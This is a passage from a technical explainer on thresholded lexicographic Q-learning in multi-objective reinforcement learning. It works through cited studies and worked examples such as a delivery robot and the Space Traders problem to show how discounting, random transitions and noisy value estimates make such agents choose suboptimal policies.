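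The agent receives no reward before it reaches a leaf, and every path ends after five moves, so neither forgotten rewards nor endless wandering can explain this result. With exact Q-values and no discounting, TLQ would choose correctly. For each side of a fork, the first table would hold the largest amount of the first nutrient available there, the second would hold the largest amount of the second nutrient among the leaves the first table accepts, and so on down the ranking.

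Discounting and learning errors are more likely causes. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a fruit with 6 units of a nutrient is worth only 4.9 at the first fork, so it would miss a threshold of 5 there despite meeting it at the leaf. Learning errors can also build up, because each table depends on the sets of actions accepted by all the tables above it. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the two mazes that the method itself is flawed.

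### Learning from what the agent will do

In the first maze, the first table overestimates the reward. It lists a wasted move beside the goal at 0.95, which is right only if the robot enters the goal on the next move. A robot that keeps hitting the wall never collects that reward. Tercan and Prabhu tried several ways to make the table's values better reflect the agent's actual behaviour.

They began with SARSA, which updates each estimate with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. If the robot keeps hitting the wall, the estimate for that move should fall until the filter rejects it, but in their experiments the policy oscillated constantly. They explain that SARSA's convergence proof requires the policy to become greedy, meaning that the agent eventually always takes the action with the highest Q-value. A thresholded agent, by design, takes actions that are not the best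 on the first objective.

Their next method, called informed targets, uses the action that the agent would choose if it followed its filter without exploring. For two objectives, the update target for the first table becomes

$$r_1 + \gamma\, Q_1(s', a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a' \in A_1(s')} Q_2(s',a')$$

Here $A_1(s')$ contains the next actions that are acceptable on the first objective, and $a^*$ is the one that the second objective prefers. This removes the optimism but introduces a cycle. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the robot in the top right cell breaks ties in favour of moving into the wall:

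1. While the filter rejects the wall, the robot enters the goal. The target for hitting the wall is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so that estimate rises above 0.9.
2. The filter now accepts both moves, and the robot chooses the wall. The target becomes 0.95 times the estimate itself, so the estimate shrinks by 0.5% at each update.
3. From 0.95, the estimate falls below 0.9 after 11 updates. The filter rejects the wall again, and the target returns to 0.95.

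A single update then raises the estimate back above the threshold. The policy keeps switching because it depends on the value of hitting the wall, which in turn depends on whether the policy hits it.

Tercan and Prabhu suggest using a more permissive filter for the targets than for the robot's choices. The estimate then oscillates around a lower level, where it no longer affects the robot's behaviour. But the quality of the final policy depends on the initial Q-values, and the problem in the second maze remains. They leave extending the method to more than two objectives for future work.

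Informed targets do not give the agent the missing memory either. In the toll example, the new first table correctly predicts that the agent will drive to the lake from the junction, so the trip will cost $14 by the coast road or $11 by the inland road, both over budget. The agent takes the cheaper inland road and still drives to the lake, because its state at the junction does not record what it has already paid.

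A third attempt, cyclic action selection, changes the filter instead of the update. It adds a threshold for the second objective, then selects the action with the highest Q-value for the first objective among those that pass both thresholds. Next to the goal, this correctly favours entering it over hitting the wall. At the start, hitting the wall has a higher Q-value for the first objective than the detour and avoids the bad tile equally well, so with exact values the robot never leaves. In Tercan and Prabhu's experiments, success depended heavily on the two thresholds, whose interaction is hard to predict.

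### Adding the past to the state

A more direct repair is to add the missing information, the remaining budget, to the state. Tercan and Prabhu do this, and they trace the idea to earlier work, including a 2006 paper by Geibel on constrained problems. In the toll example, "at the junction" becomes "at the junction with $4 left" or "at the junction with $7 left", and the best road from each can differ.

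Tercan and Prabhu then replace the two objectives with a single reward. In the simplest version, all the pleasure comes from the final destination. A driver who finishes within the budget receives that pleasure, and one who finishes over it receives a penalty proportional to the excess. They prove that this version ranks complete trips in the same order as the original problem. Ordinary Q-learning can solve it, with its usual convergence guarantee. If the trip also brings pleasure along the way, as in the toll example, the designer can also add the pleasure so far to the state. The coast road and the old town then rank highest.

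With discounting, the agent also has to know how much time has passed, because it can reach the same state with the same accumulated reward at different times, and the discount on its future rewards will then differ. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, say that the literature on multi-objective Q-learning had not identified this need. They suggest storing $\gamma^t$ instead of $t$, because it stays between 0 and 1.

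They make an exception for problems with rewards only in terminal states, where the agent doesn't need to track past rewards. But if the threshold applies to a discounted return, the agent may still need to know the time. With a threshold of 0.85 in the first maze, the formula at the start of this section requires a Q-value of 0.85 on the first move, 0.895 on the second, 0.942 on the third and 0.991 on the fourth. This sets a deadline of four moves. If the robot wastes its first move, it can't complete the detour in time and has to cross the bad tile. Once the state includes the time, the second table records that loss, so the robot starts the detour immediately and enters the goal on the fourth move.

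The second maze works the same way. A threshold of 0.55 sets a deadline of 12 moves, and the best route within it runs up the right-hand column. The robot avoids the two rows with higher penalties and crosses the two with lower ones. It can now use its two extra moves where they reduce the total penalty most, instead of judging each detour by the same cut-off.

Without discounting, neither addition makes the robot finish, because reaching the goal is worth the same however late the robot arrives. The designer therefore has to set an explicit deadline.

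The main drawback of this repair is that it greatly increases the number of states. If the agent tracks three thresholded objectives at 100 levels each, every original state becomes a million states, even before adding the time. The single reward can also make learning harder. Until the agent learns to stay within the budget, every trip it completes brings a penalty, and Tercan and Prabhu warn that it may learn to avoid finishing.

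With several thresholds, the designer also needs to know which ones the agent can meet together. Tercan and Prabhu propose adding them in order of importance until the problem becomes unsolvable, or using binary search to find that point. Eight thresholds would take up to eight training runs if added one at a time, or four with binary search. But if a run fails, the designer can't easily tell whether the thresholds are incompatible or the agent just needs more training.

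An agent that tracks past rewards must also keep measuring them after training. An ordinary Q-learner doesn't need to, because it can choose actions from the state alone once its tables are complete. Vamplew and Foale (2026) state the need for continued rewards in their title, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. Measuring them is easy for tolls, which the car can add up as it pays them, but harder if the rewards came from a simulator or from people who scored the agent's behaviour during training.

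For some other non-linear preferences, even adding the full history to the state is not enough. Vamplew and colleagues give a deterministic example in which the preference is twice the first return minus the product of the other two. From one state, the agent can obtain (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), and each scores 9. If it chooses between them at random, it learns their average, (7, −3, −3), as the value at the previous state. That average scores only 5, so the agent prefers another route that scores 7. A thresholded order avoids this problem if the state includes the past, because tied outcomes either all reach a threshold or have the same value below it, so averaging them leaves the clipped values unchanged.

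### Why the convergence theorem still holds

None of these failures contradicts Theorem 1, which covers only strict priority. In the first maze at $\gamma = 0.95$, the smallest real difference between Q-values on the first objective is about 0.045, between moves worth 0.9025 and 0.857. With a tolerance smaller than this, the agent learns to cross the bad tile, which is correct under a strict order because the direct route has a return of 0.95 on the first objective and the detour only 0.857.

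The designer who wants the detour is willing to give up 0.093 of the first objective for a better result on the second. The theorem excludes this kind of deliberate slack.

The undiscounted version of the maze falls outside the theorem for another reason. Without discounting, the theorem's third condition requires every policy to end the episode eventually, but a policy that keeps moving the robot into a wall never does.

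## Why random transitions defeat the method

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the delivery robot works at site A or site B. Its owner requires an average success rate of at least 0.92. Each site has a risky route and a safe one:

| Site | Route | Probability of success | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Risky | 0.9 | 2 |
| A | Safe | 1 | 10 |
| B | Risky | 0.7 | 1 |
| B | Safe | 1 | 10 |

The best plan is to take the risky route at A and the safe one at B. It succeeds with probability (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95 and takes (2 + 10)/2 = 6 hours on average. TLQ misses this plan because its filter applies the 0.92 threshold at each site separately. The risky route succeeds with probability 0.9 at A and 0.7 at B, so the filter rejects it at both sites. The robot therefore always takes the safe route and needs 10 hours.

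The Q-values here are exact, and the robot has received no rewards before it reaches a site, so adding past rewards to the state does not help. The difficulty comes from SER, which applies the threshold to the average over both results of the coin. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the success rates at the two sites, the owner requires

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q_A + \tfrac{1}{2}q_B \ge 0.92, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q_A \ge 1.84 - q_B$$

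If the robot plays safe at B, a success rate of 0.84 is enough at A. If it takes the risk at B, it needs 1.14 at A, which is impossible. Whether an action is acceptable in one branch therefore depends on what the robot does in the others and how often it reaches them. The Q-values at A contain neither piece of information.

A lower threshold of 0.85 would give the right plan for this coin, but not for every coin. Suppose the robot goes to A 90% of the time. Taking the risky route at A and the safe route at B now gives a success rate of only 0.91. The best plan is to take the safe route at A and the risky route at B, with a success rate of 0.97 and an average of 9.1 hours. The routes and their Q-values are the same as before, yet the right choice has changed at both sites. No single threshold can produce this plan, because it would have to accept 0.7 and reject 0.9.

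With more branches, the choice becomes a knapsack problem. Each risk saves some time but uses up some of the permitted failures, and the best set of risks to take can depend on all the branches. Twenty sites with two routes each give over a million combinations.

A strict lexicographic order avoids the problem. Maximizing the average success rate requires maximizing the rate at each site, so a high rate at one site can't make up for a lower rate than necessary at another. This is why Theorem 1 can allow random transitions. Skalse and colleagues define optimality by the expected return on each objective, which is SER. Ding and colleagues describe that work as addressing ESR instead, and give this as the reason it is exempt from the problem.

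### Space Traders

Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati described the problem in 2007 for planners that know the transition probabilities. In their example, the first action costs 1 and leads to a rare branch with probability 0.2 or a common branch with probability 0.8. The overall plan must succeed at least 60% of the time. In the rare branch, one plan always succeeds and costs 50, and another succeeds half the time and costs 10. In the common branch, the only plan that can succeed does so 75% of the time and costs 30.

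Testing each branch against 0.6 rules out the cheap plan in the rare branch, so the overall success rate is 80% and the cost is 35. Using the cheap plan there would reduce the cost to 27 and the overall success rate to 70%, which is still above 0.6.

In *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) say that researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning had largely overlooked this analysis. Using a problem called Space Traders, they show that the consequences for Q-learning can be worse than excessive caution.

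A ship carries cargo from its home planet to a far planet and returns with the payment. It earns 1 on the first objective if it gets home and 0 otherwise. On the second, it receives a penalty equal to the time it spends. For each leg, it can take an indirect route that is always safe, a direct route where pirates may stop it, or an instant but unreliable teleporter. Any failure ends the episode.

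| Leg | Route | Probability of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | Indirect | 1 | 12 | – | 12 |
| Outward | Direct | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Outward | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | Indirect | 1 | 10 | – | 10 |
| Return | Direct | 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| Return | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three routes on each leg, there are nine deterministic policies. In the table below, the first letter of each name is the outward route and the second is the return route.

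| Policy | Probability of success | Mean time | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1 | 22 | – |
| ID | 0.9 | 19.9 | DI |
| IT | 0.85 | 12 | TI |
| DI | 0.9 | 14.5 | – |
| DD | 0.81 | 12.61 | TI |
| DT | 0.765 | 5.5 | – |
| TI | 0.85 | 8.5 | – |
| TD | 0.765 | 6.715 | DT |
| TT | 0.7225 | 0 | – |

The ship must succeed at least 88% of the time and should otherwise be as fast as possible. Only II, ID and DI meet the requirement, and DI is the fastest of them. No weighted sum selects DI, because it lies in a concave part of the Pareto front.

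### How learning reaches a dominated policy

Thresholded Q-learning settles on ID, which has the same success rate as DI but takes 5.4 units longer. With accurate values, the steps are as follows:

1. At the far planet, the three routes home have values of (1, −10), (0.9, −7.9) and (0.85, 0). The filter removes the teleporter because 0.85 is below 0.88. The direct route is the faster of the other two, so the agent chooses it.
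2. The values at home now assume a direct return. They are (0.9, −19.9) for the indirect route out, (0.81, −12.61) for the direct route and (0.765, −6.715) for the teleporter.
3. Only the indirect route reaches 0.88, so the agent takes it.

The requirement allows only one direct flight. Compared with II, a direct flight out saves 7.5 units of time, partly because a ship that fails early spends no time on the return, while a direct flight back saves only 2.1. But the agent learns values backwards from the end of the episode, so it chooses how to fly the return leg first and uses up the permitted risk there, where it saves less time.

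Past rewards cannot correct this, because every ship that reaches the far planet has earned 0 on the first objective, whichever route it took. The correction requires the share of ships that failed on the way. After a direct flight out, only 90% arrive, so the return must succeed with probability at least 0.88/0.9 ≈ 0.978, and only the indirect route is safe enough. After an indirect flight out, the return needs a success probability of only 0.88.

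The exact mistake depends on the learning rule. Vamplew and colleagues update every Q-value using the action that the agent itself would choose next, much like Tercan and Prabhu's informed targets. The versions of TLQ described earlier miss DI in other ways:

- With unclipped values, the first table records the best attainable success rate. The direct route out is therefore worth 0.9 and passes the filter. The ship flies direct both ways and succeeds only 81% of the time.
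- With clipped values, a successful direct return counts as 0.88, so the average for that route is 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792. Only the indirect routes pass, and the ship takes 22 units of time.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021) confirmed the failure by experiment in the journal version, *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*. They trained 20 agents for 20,000 episodes each. ID was the most common result, and only one agent finished with DI, which they attribute to chance.

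### Random rewards are easier to handle

The same paper separates random transitions from random rewards. In its test problem, the first step always leads to the same state but earns either 1 or 3 on the first objective, with equal probability. The agent then chooses one of five final actions, and the threshold on the total is 4.4.

An agent that tracks the reward it actually received chooses one action after receiving 1 and another after receiving 3. Every episode then reaches the threshold, which suits ESR, and the average return is (4.6, 5). For SER, Vamplew and colleagues make the agent track the expected reward of each past action instead. The agent then counts the first step as 2 whether it received 1 or 3, and always chooses an action worth (2.5, 6). The average return is (4.5, 6), which still meets the threshold and is better on the second objective. In their experiment, 19 of 20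 agents learned this policy.

This works because every episode passes through the same state, so there are no other branches to consider and the agent needs to know only the average of what came before. The same algorithm failed when Vamplew and colleagues used it in the Space Traders experiment.

### Four approaches on Space Traders

Ding and colleagues tested whether changes to the rewards or the algorithm could solve the problem. They ran each method 20 times for 20,000 episodes and counted how often the final policy was the best deterministic one under SER. They also made two variants of Space Traders. One adds a third state, which delays the penalty for a failed direct flight out. The other swaps the times of the two legs, which makes ID the best policy, with a time of 15.5 units compared with 18.7 for DI.

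| Method | Problem | Best policy | Found it, learning rate falling to zero | Found it, fixed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original | DI | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Penalty for failure | Original | DI | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Penalty for failure | Extra state | DI | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Global statistics | Original | DI | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Global statistics | Swapped times | ID | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
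| Policy options | Original | DI | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Policy options | Swapped times | ID | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Policy options | Extra state | DI | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The last column is lower mainly because a fixed learning rate leaves more noise in the Q-values. The falling rate therefore gives a clearer test of each method. With the falling rate, the baseline chose ID in all 20 runs, as the calculation above predicts.

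The first repair changes only the rewards, by adding a penalty for failure. A failed flight now earns −1 on the first objective instead of 0, so the equivalent threshold becomes 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. A direct flight out has an expected reward of −0.1, which the agent adds to the value of each return flight from the far planet. A direct return is worth 0.8, so the total is 0.7 and the filter rejects it. An indirect return brings the total to 0.9, which passes, so the agent finds DI.

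In the variant with an extra state, a successful ship no longer takes any step that carries the penalty. It arrives at the far planet with an expected past reward of 0, and the agent returns to ID. Ding and colleagues conclude that designing a suitable reward may be difficult or impossible in general.

The repair can fail even without the extra state. The agent's total of 0.7 for two direct flights is too high, because only 90% of ships reach the far planet. The true average is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. Both figures are below the threshold of 0.76, so the error is harmless. But if the owner required a success rate of 82%, the threshold would be 0.64, which lies between them. The agent would then choose IT, which takes 12 units, although TI succeeds just as often and takes 8.5.

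**Global statistics.** Multi-objective Stochastic State Q-learning (MOSS) estimates what each action would do to the average over all episodes. The agent records $p(s)$, the share of episodes that visit state $s$. It also tracks $P(s)$, the average reward collected before reaching $s$, and $\bar E_s$, the average return of episodes that never visit $s$. It then filters actions by

$$U(s,a) = p(s)\left[P(s) + Q(s,a)\right] + \left(1-p(s)\right)\bar E_s$$

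If 90% of ships reach the far planet, the direct return scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on the first objective and fails the filter. The indirect return scores 0.9 and passes, so the agent finds DI.

On the variant with swapped times, MOSS still chose DI in every run. The best policy there takes the indirect route out, so every ship that follows it reaches the far planet. But the agent also counts failed exploratory flights, and once these push $p(s)$ below about 0.978, the direct return appears to miss the threshold. The agent therefore avoids risk on the return leg in both problems, which happens to be right in the original. Ding and colleagues tried collecting the statistics in a separate phase without exploration, but this did not solve the problem.

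Even with accurate statistics, the learner would still have to coordinate its choices. In the opening example, suppose the required success rate is 0.84. The best plan is to play safe at A and take the risk at B, which needs 5.5 hours. A robot that already does the reverse needs 6 hours. To improve, it would have to change both choices together, because adding the risk at B alone would lower the success rate to 0.8, and giving up the risk at A alone would add 4 hours.

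**Policy options.** In the last method, the agent commits to one of the nine policies at the start of each episode. It learns each policy's average return and applies the threshold to those averages, so it makes no separate decision at the far planet. The method worked in 59 of 60 runs across the three problems. This supports the diagnosis that local decisions cause the failure, since the agent still learns values from experience and uses the same threshold.

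The method is impractical for larger problems, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Whether ESR avoids the problem

Under ESR, the agent can treat each branch separately. If branch $b$ occurs with probability $p_b$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})] = \sum_b p_b\,\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G}) \mid b]$$

Each branch adds its own term, so improving one never changes what is best in another. SER applies the preference $u$ after averaging, so the best choice in one branch can depend on what happens in the others.

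The agent still needs to know its past rewards. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) derive an extended Bellman equation for ESR that includes the time and the reward collected so far. They use it to find approximately optimal policies, but their guarantee requires a smooth preference, so it doesn't cover a hard threshold, where the preference jumps.

Vamplew and colleagues agree that ESR would remove the problem but reject it for Space Traders. ESR optimizes a different objective from the owner's. As with the single parcel, a threshold on a probability has no effect under ESR, so the agent would choose II, which takes 22 units of time, even though the owner would accept DI, which takes 14.5.

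The owner may also want a minimum success rate in each branch. If customers at site A would object to a 10% failure rate no matter how well the robot did at site B, the local filter gives the right answer in the opening example. The 10 hours are a mistake only if successes at one site can make up for failures at the other.

### Alternatives

If the ship can choose at random, it can do better than DI. Vamplew and colleagues propose choosing TI with probability 0.65 and II with probability 0.35 at the start of each episode. This succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.225 time units on average, which beats DI on both objectives. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the success rate is exactly 88% and the average time falls to 11.2.

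Ordinary Q-learning on weighted sums can find both policies, so this approach needs no thresholds during learning. But individual trips vary widely. A successful trip takes 10 units under TI and 22 under II, and the owner may prefer consistent results. Vamplew and colleagues suggest a further criterion for such cases, maximising SER while limiting variation between episodes.

For deterministic policies, they consider three other families of methods:

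- **Learning several policies at once.** Each state stores a set of value vectors instead of one. At home, the set would contain the five undominated policies, and the owner could choose DI from it. The agent must then remember which return route belongs to that choice, and existing algorithms do not always record this when transitions are random. The sets also differ in size between states, which ordinary neural networks cannot easily represent.
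- **Planning with a model.** Bryce and colleagues designed a search algorithm, MOLAO*, for this kind of problem. It requires known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. A learning agent might estimate the probabilities first, but Vamplew and colleagues knew of no one who had tried this.
- **Adjusting the policy directly.** Policy-search methods evaluate the policy as a whole, so they do not make separate decisions in each branch. They most naturally produce random policies. Ding and colleagues cite later work by Röpke and colleagues (2024), in which such methods usually moved towards deterministic policies during training.

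*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Non-Linear Scalarization* (Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan, 2021) is an example of the policy-based approach. The method uses occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. Average rewards are weighted sums of these frequencies, so the agent can apply a preference to the averages directly. The method assumes that the preference is concave, which is true of the clipped value $\min(v,\tau)$ but not of a rule that rejects every policy below 88%.

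One value-based method, Vincent's K-learning (2024), has also had some success. It bases the agent's values on its whole path so far, not just its current state. Ding and colleagues report that it usually finds the best policy under SER on the problems from the 2021 paper. However, when the values are stored in tables, its memory use grows exponentially with the number of states.

Ding and colleagues also suggest learning the full distribution of returns instead of only the average. Their other suggestion is to let the agent commit to a plan for several steps and reconsider it only in states where the next transition is certain. This second idea cannot help in Space Traders, where both decision states have random transitions, but it might make policy options practical in problems with less randomness.

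Ding and colleagues also think that the test problems helped hide the failure. Three of the four environments in the 2011 benchmark set, including Deep Sea Treasure, are fully deterministic. A newer collection, MO-Gymnasium, has more randomness, but often only in the starting state. Space Traders can show that a method fails, but it has only two decision states, so they call for larger problems with random transitions and rewards.

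## How errors in value estimates change the chosen action

The failures described so far occur even when every Q-value is exact. A learning agent has only estimates, and a filter can turn a small error in one of them into a large change in behaviour.

Suppose the delivery robot needs at least a 0.95 probability of intact delivery and has two routes. The ring road has value (0.99, −20). New flooring has made the main hall safer, and its value is now (0.955, −6). Both routes meet the threshold, so the robot should take the hall, which is faster. But if it underestimates the hall's safety by 0.01, at 0.945, the filter removes the hall and the trip takes 14 minutes longer. If the ring road took 20 hours, the same error would lengthen the trip by almost 20 hours.

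With a weighted sum, a small error can do only a little damage. At 200 minutes per unit of probability, the hall scores 185 and the ring road 178. The error lowers the hall's score by 2, so the robot still takes the hall. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Ding and colleagues give the general argument. Suppose $a_1$ is the better action, but an error of $\epsilon$ in the score of $a_2$ makes the agent prefer $a_2$. Then

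$$Q(a_2) < Q(a_1) < Q(a_2) + \epsilon$$

so the mistake costs less than $\epsilon$. A filter has no such limit, because the loss on the second objective does not depend on the size of the error on the first.

The paper's own example shows the opposite mistake, in which the agent accepts an action it should reject. The agent chooses between two actions with returns (10, 5) and (8.5, 6). The utility is the second return, minus 100 if the first return is not above 8.8. (The paper prints the threshold as 0.88, but the example only works with 8.8.) If an error of 0.5 raises the estimate of 8.5 to 9, the agent chooses that action and expects a utility of 6, but the true utility is −94.

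Most of that loss comes from the penalty of 100 for missing the threshold. The agent falls short by only 0.3 on the first objective. An action that the filter wrongly accepts cannot miss the threshold by more than the error in its estimate. Wrongly rejecting an action, as in the robot's case, can reduce the value achieved on the second objective by any amount.

### How one damaged parcel changes the policy

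A single bad outcome can cause an error of 0.01. Suppose the robot's estimate for the hall is correct at 0.955, and its learning rate is fixed at 0.01. After one damaged parcel, the estimate falls to 0.99 × 0.955 ≈ 0.945, and the filter removes the hall.

From then on, the robot uses the hall only when it explores. It needs nine intact deliveries there to bring the estimate back above 0.95. If it explores on 5% of trips and picks one of the two routes at random, this takes about 360 trips, nearly all of them 14 minutes longer than necessary.

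The robot corrects an overestimate much sooner than an underestimate, because it takes an overestimated route on almost every trip and observes the damage. Mistaken rejections therefore tend to last longer than mistaken acceptances.

The switch also changes what the robot learns about earlier states. Suppose a 4-minute drive leads from the depot to the junction where the two routes begin. The time target for this drive is −4 − 6 = −10 while the hall passes the filter, and −4 − 20 = −24 when the hall is removed. Each time the hall's estimate crosses the threshold, the drive's time estimate starts moving towards the other target.

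In the version of TLQ that Ding and colleagues tested, the first table also learns from the action that the agent would choose next. An estimate on the primary objective can then cross its own threshold repeatedly. Suppose the drive to the junction damages 3% of parcels, which ends the trip. On the first objective, the drive is worth 0.97 × 0.955 ≈ 0.926 if the robot continues through the hall, and 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.960 if it takes the ring road. The depot also offers a slow bypass worth (0.96, −40). The policy can then go through a cycle:

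1. While the filter accepts the hall, the estimate for the drive falls towards 0.926. Once it is below 0.95, the robot takes the bypass.
2. During exploration, a damaged parcel pushes the hall's estimate below 0.95. The robot now prefers the ring road at the junction, so the target for the drive rises to 0.960 and its estimate climbs back above 0.95.
3. The robot drives to the junction again and takes the ring road. A few intact exploratory trips restore the hall's estimate, and the target for the drive falls back to 0.926.

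The best plan is to drive to the junction and take the ring road. This plan is worth about (0.960, −23.4), because only 97% of trips reach the ring road. The robot follows this plan only while it underestimates the hall's value. With exact values, it would always take the bypass, because the filter applies the threshold at the junction without counting the earlier risk.

### Noise in the Space Traders experiments

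Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) reported this problem in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. Their agents had a main task and a second objective that penalised side effects, and they chose actions by several rules based on lexicographic order. In the experiments, noisy Q-values interacted with these rules in a way that the researchers described as previously unreported and expected to matter for multi-objective learning in general.

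Ding and colleagues measured the effect on Space Traders, where the ship must succeed at least 88% of the time. Their fixed learning rate was 0.01. At that rate, an estimate always remains about as noisy as a plain average over 199 episodes, however long training lasts. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, the standard deviation of its estimate is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\, p(1-p)}{2-\alpha}}$$

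DI, the best deterministic policy, succeeds 90% of the time, which is 0.02 above the threshold. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.021, so if the errors are roughly normal, DI appears to miss the requirement about one time in six. TI succeeds 85% of the time, and its standard deviation is 0.025, so it appears to meet the requirement about one time in eight. When it does, the agent prefers TI because it is faster.

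Ding and colleagues found that training with a fixed learning rate produced a wide spread of final policies. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended with each one. Only DI, ID and II meet the requirement.

| Method | DI | ID | II | IT | TI | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for failure | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Global statistics | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
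| Policy options | 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Across the four methods, 14 of 80 runs ended with a policy that missed the requirement. When Ding and colleagues reduced the learning rate linearly to zero during training, no runs did.

The last row gives the clearest measure of noise. Policy options involve no local decisions, so only noise can explain the six runs that missed DI. DD succeeds only 81% of the time, but in one run it had several lucky successes in a row and twice became the agent's preferred policy, just before episode 10,000 and again around episode 18,000.

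The falling learning rate also made the baseline stable. In a representative run, its policy stopped changing after about 15,000 episodes. But the baseline still settled on ID instead of DI, so a stable policy is not necessarily the best one.

### Two biases from clipping

Li and Czarnecki had already described a different effect of noise in 2018. If the agent clips its update targets, as in the version of TLQ with clipped values, positive and negative errors do not cancel out, and the estimates are too low on average.

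The first reason is random outcomes. Let $X$ be the unclipped target, which varies from one sample to the next. The clipped target $\min(\tau, X)$ is never above $\tau$ and never above $X$. Its average is therefore never above $\tau$ or $\mathbb{E}[X]$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(\tau, X)] \le \min(\tau, \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Suppose a single move earns either 12 or 4 parcels, with equal probability, and the threshold is 8. The planning equation of Gábor and colleagues uses the average reward of 8, which meets the threshold. A learner that observes one outcome at a time clips 12 to 8, so its estimate approaches 6, the average of 8 and 4. Lowering the learning rate makes the estimate steadier, but it still settles at 6.

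The second reason is approximation error, which matters most when a neural network stores the Q-values. Li and Czarnecki consider a safety objective with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a threshold $\tau$ between −1 and 0. If the car is safe now and can stay safe, the correct clipped value is $\tau$ both in this state and in the next. Let $\hat Q'$ be the network's highest estimate among the allowed actions in the next state. The new target is $\min(\tau, \gamma \hat Q')$, which equals $\tau$ only if

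$$\gamma \hat Q' \ge \tau, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat Q' \ge \frac{\tau}{\gamma}$$

The true value of the next state is $\tau$, so the network may underestimate it by at most

$$\tau - \frac{\tau}{\gamma} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)\tau$$

With $\tau = -0.5$, this margin is about 0.056 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.005 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and 0.0005 at $\gamma = 0.999$. It therefore almost disappears when the agent has to plan far ahead.

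An underestimate of 0.01 exceeds the margin, because the target becomes 0.99 × (−0.51) ≈ −0.505. A safe action then looks slightly worse than another safe action with an estimate of exactly −0.5. The filter keeps only the actions with the highest clipped value, so it discards the first action even if that action is much better on the next objective. An overestimate of 0.01 has no effect, because clipping brings the target back to −0.5.

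If the rewards and the threshold are positive, the formula gives a negative margin. The target then falls below the threshold even when the estimates are exact, as in the earlier example, where discounting reduced a clipped value of 8 to 7.2.

Storing unclipped values removes both biases from the table, but noise can still move an estimate across the threshold when the agent chooses an action. Li and Czarnecki observed that the Q-values learned by deep networks are very inaccurate in practice, which was one of their reasons for replacing the fixed threshold with a permitted loss relative to the best learned Q-value.

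### Overestimated values

Q-learning tends to overestimate values. With one reward, overestimation may do no harm, since adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. But with a fixed threshold, overestimating every action's value by $\delta$ has the same effect on the filter as lowering the threshold by $\delta$.

Vamplew and colleagues tested this in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They used a variant of Deep Sea Treasure with ten undominated deterministic policies, only four of which a weighted sum can find. Instead of training an agent, they took the true value of each policy, added an error and selected the policy that then looked best. They did this 1,000 times for each of three preferences, drawing new weights or a new threshold each time:

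- a weighted sum of treasure and time
- a threshold on time, with treasure as the second objective
- the Chebyshev distance, which judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point

Adding the same error to every value caused no mistakes with the weighted sum. With the thresholded order, it caused a substantial number of mistakes even when the errors were smallest, and the choice was almost always wrong when they were largest, at around 5. The Chebyshev distance came between the two. The thresholded order also lost more utility than the Chebyshev distance, as a share of the worst possible loss.

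In one example, the time threshold is −13 and the estimation error is 2.5. One policy collects 18.5 treasure in 14 moves, so its true time value is −14 and it misses the threshold by one move. The error raises its estimated time value to −11.5, which meets the threshold, and the policy rises from eighth place to first.

The thresholds in the experiment were spread evenly between −20 and 0, which helps explain why small errors mattered. Nine policies can cause a wrong choice by appearing to meet a threshold they miss. The fastest policy is not among them because the agent chooses it anyway if every policy misses the threshold. With an error of 0.2, each of the nine wrongly appears to meet 1% of the thresholds, so the agent should choose wrongly about 9% of the time.

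When Vamplew and colleagues drew a separate error for each policy and objective, the errors led to worse choices under all three preferences. The weighted sum still led to far fewer wrong choices than the thresholded order, and to a smaller loss of utility. The Chebyshev distance led to more wrong choices than the weighted sum, but its average loss was slightly smaller for larger errors.

The size of the thresholded losses depends partly on the utility function, which scores a policy by its treasure if the policy meets the time limit and by minus its time if it does not. The score of the policy in the example therefore falls from 18.5 to −14 because the policy is one move late. An owner who would barely notice one extra move would consider this a much smaller mistake.

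A uniform error does not change which actions a slack-based filter keeps, because it shifts the best value and the value of every other action by the same amount. This supports Li and Czarnecki's preference for slack when learned values are inaccurate. Slack does not protect against errors that differ between actions, because the filter may then measure the permitted loss from an action that looks best only because the agent has overestimated its value.

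### Value function interference

Noise can also cause mistakes through averaging. A Q-value averages over several possible futures, and the utility of that average can differ from the average utility of those futures. Vamplew and colleagues call the resulting mistakes value function interference.

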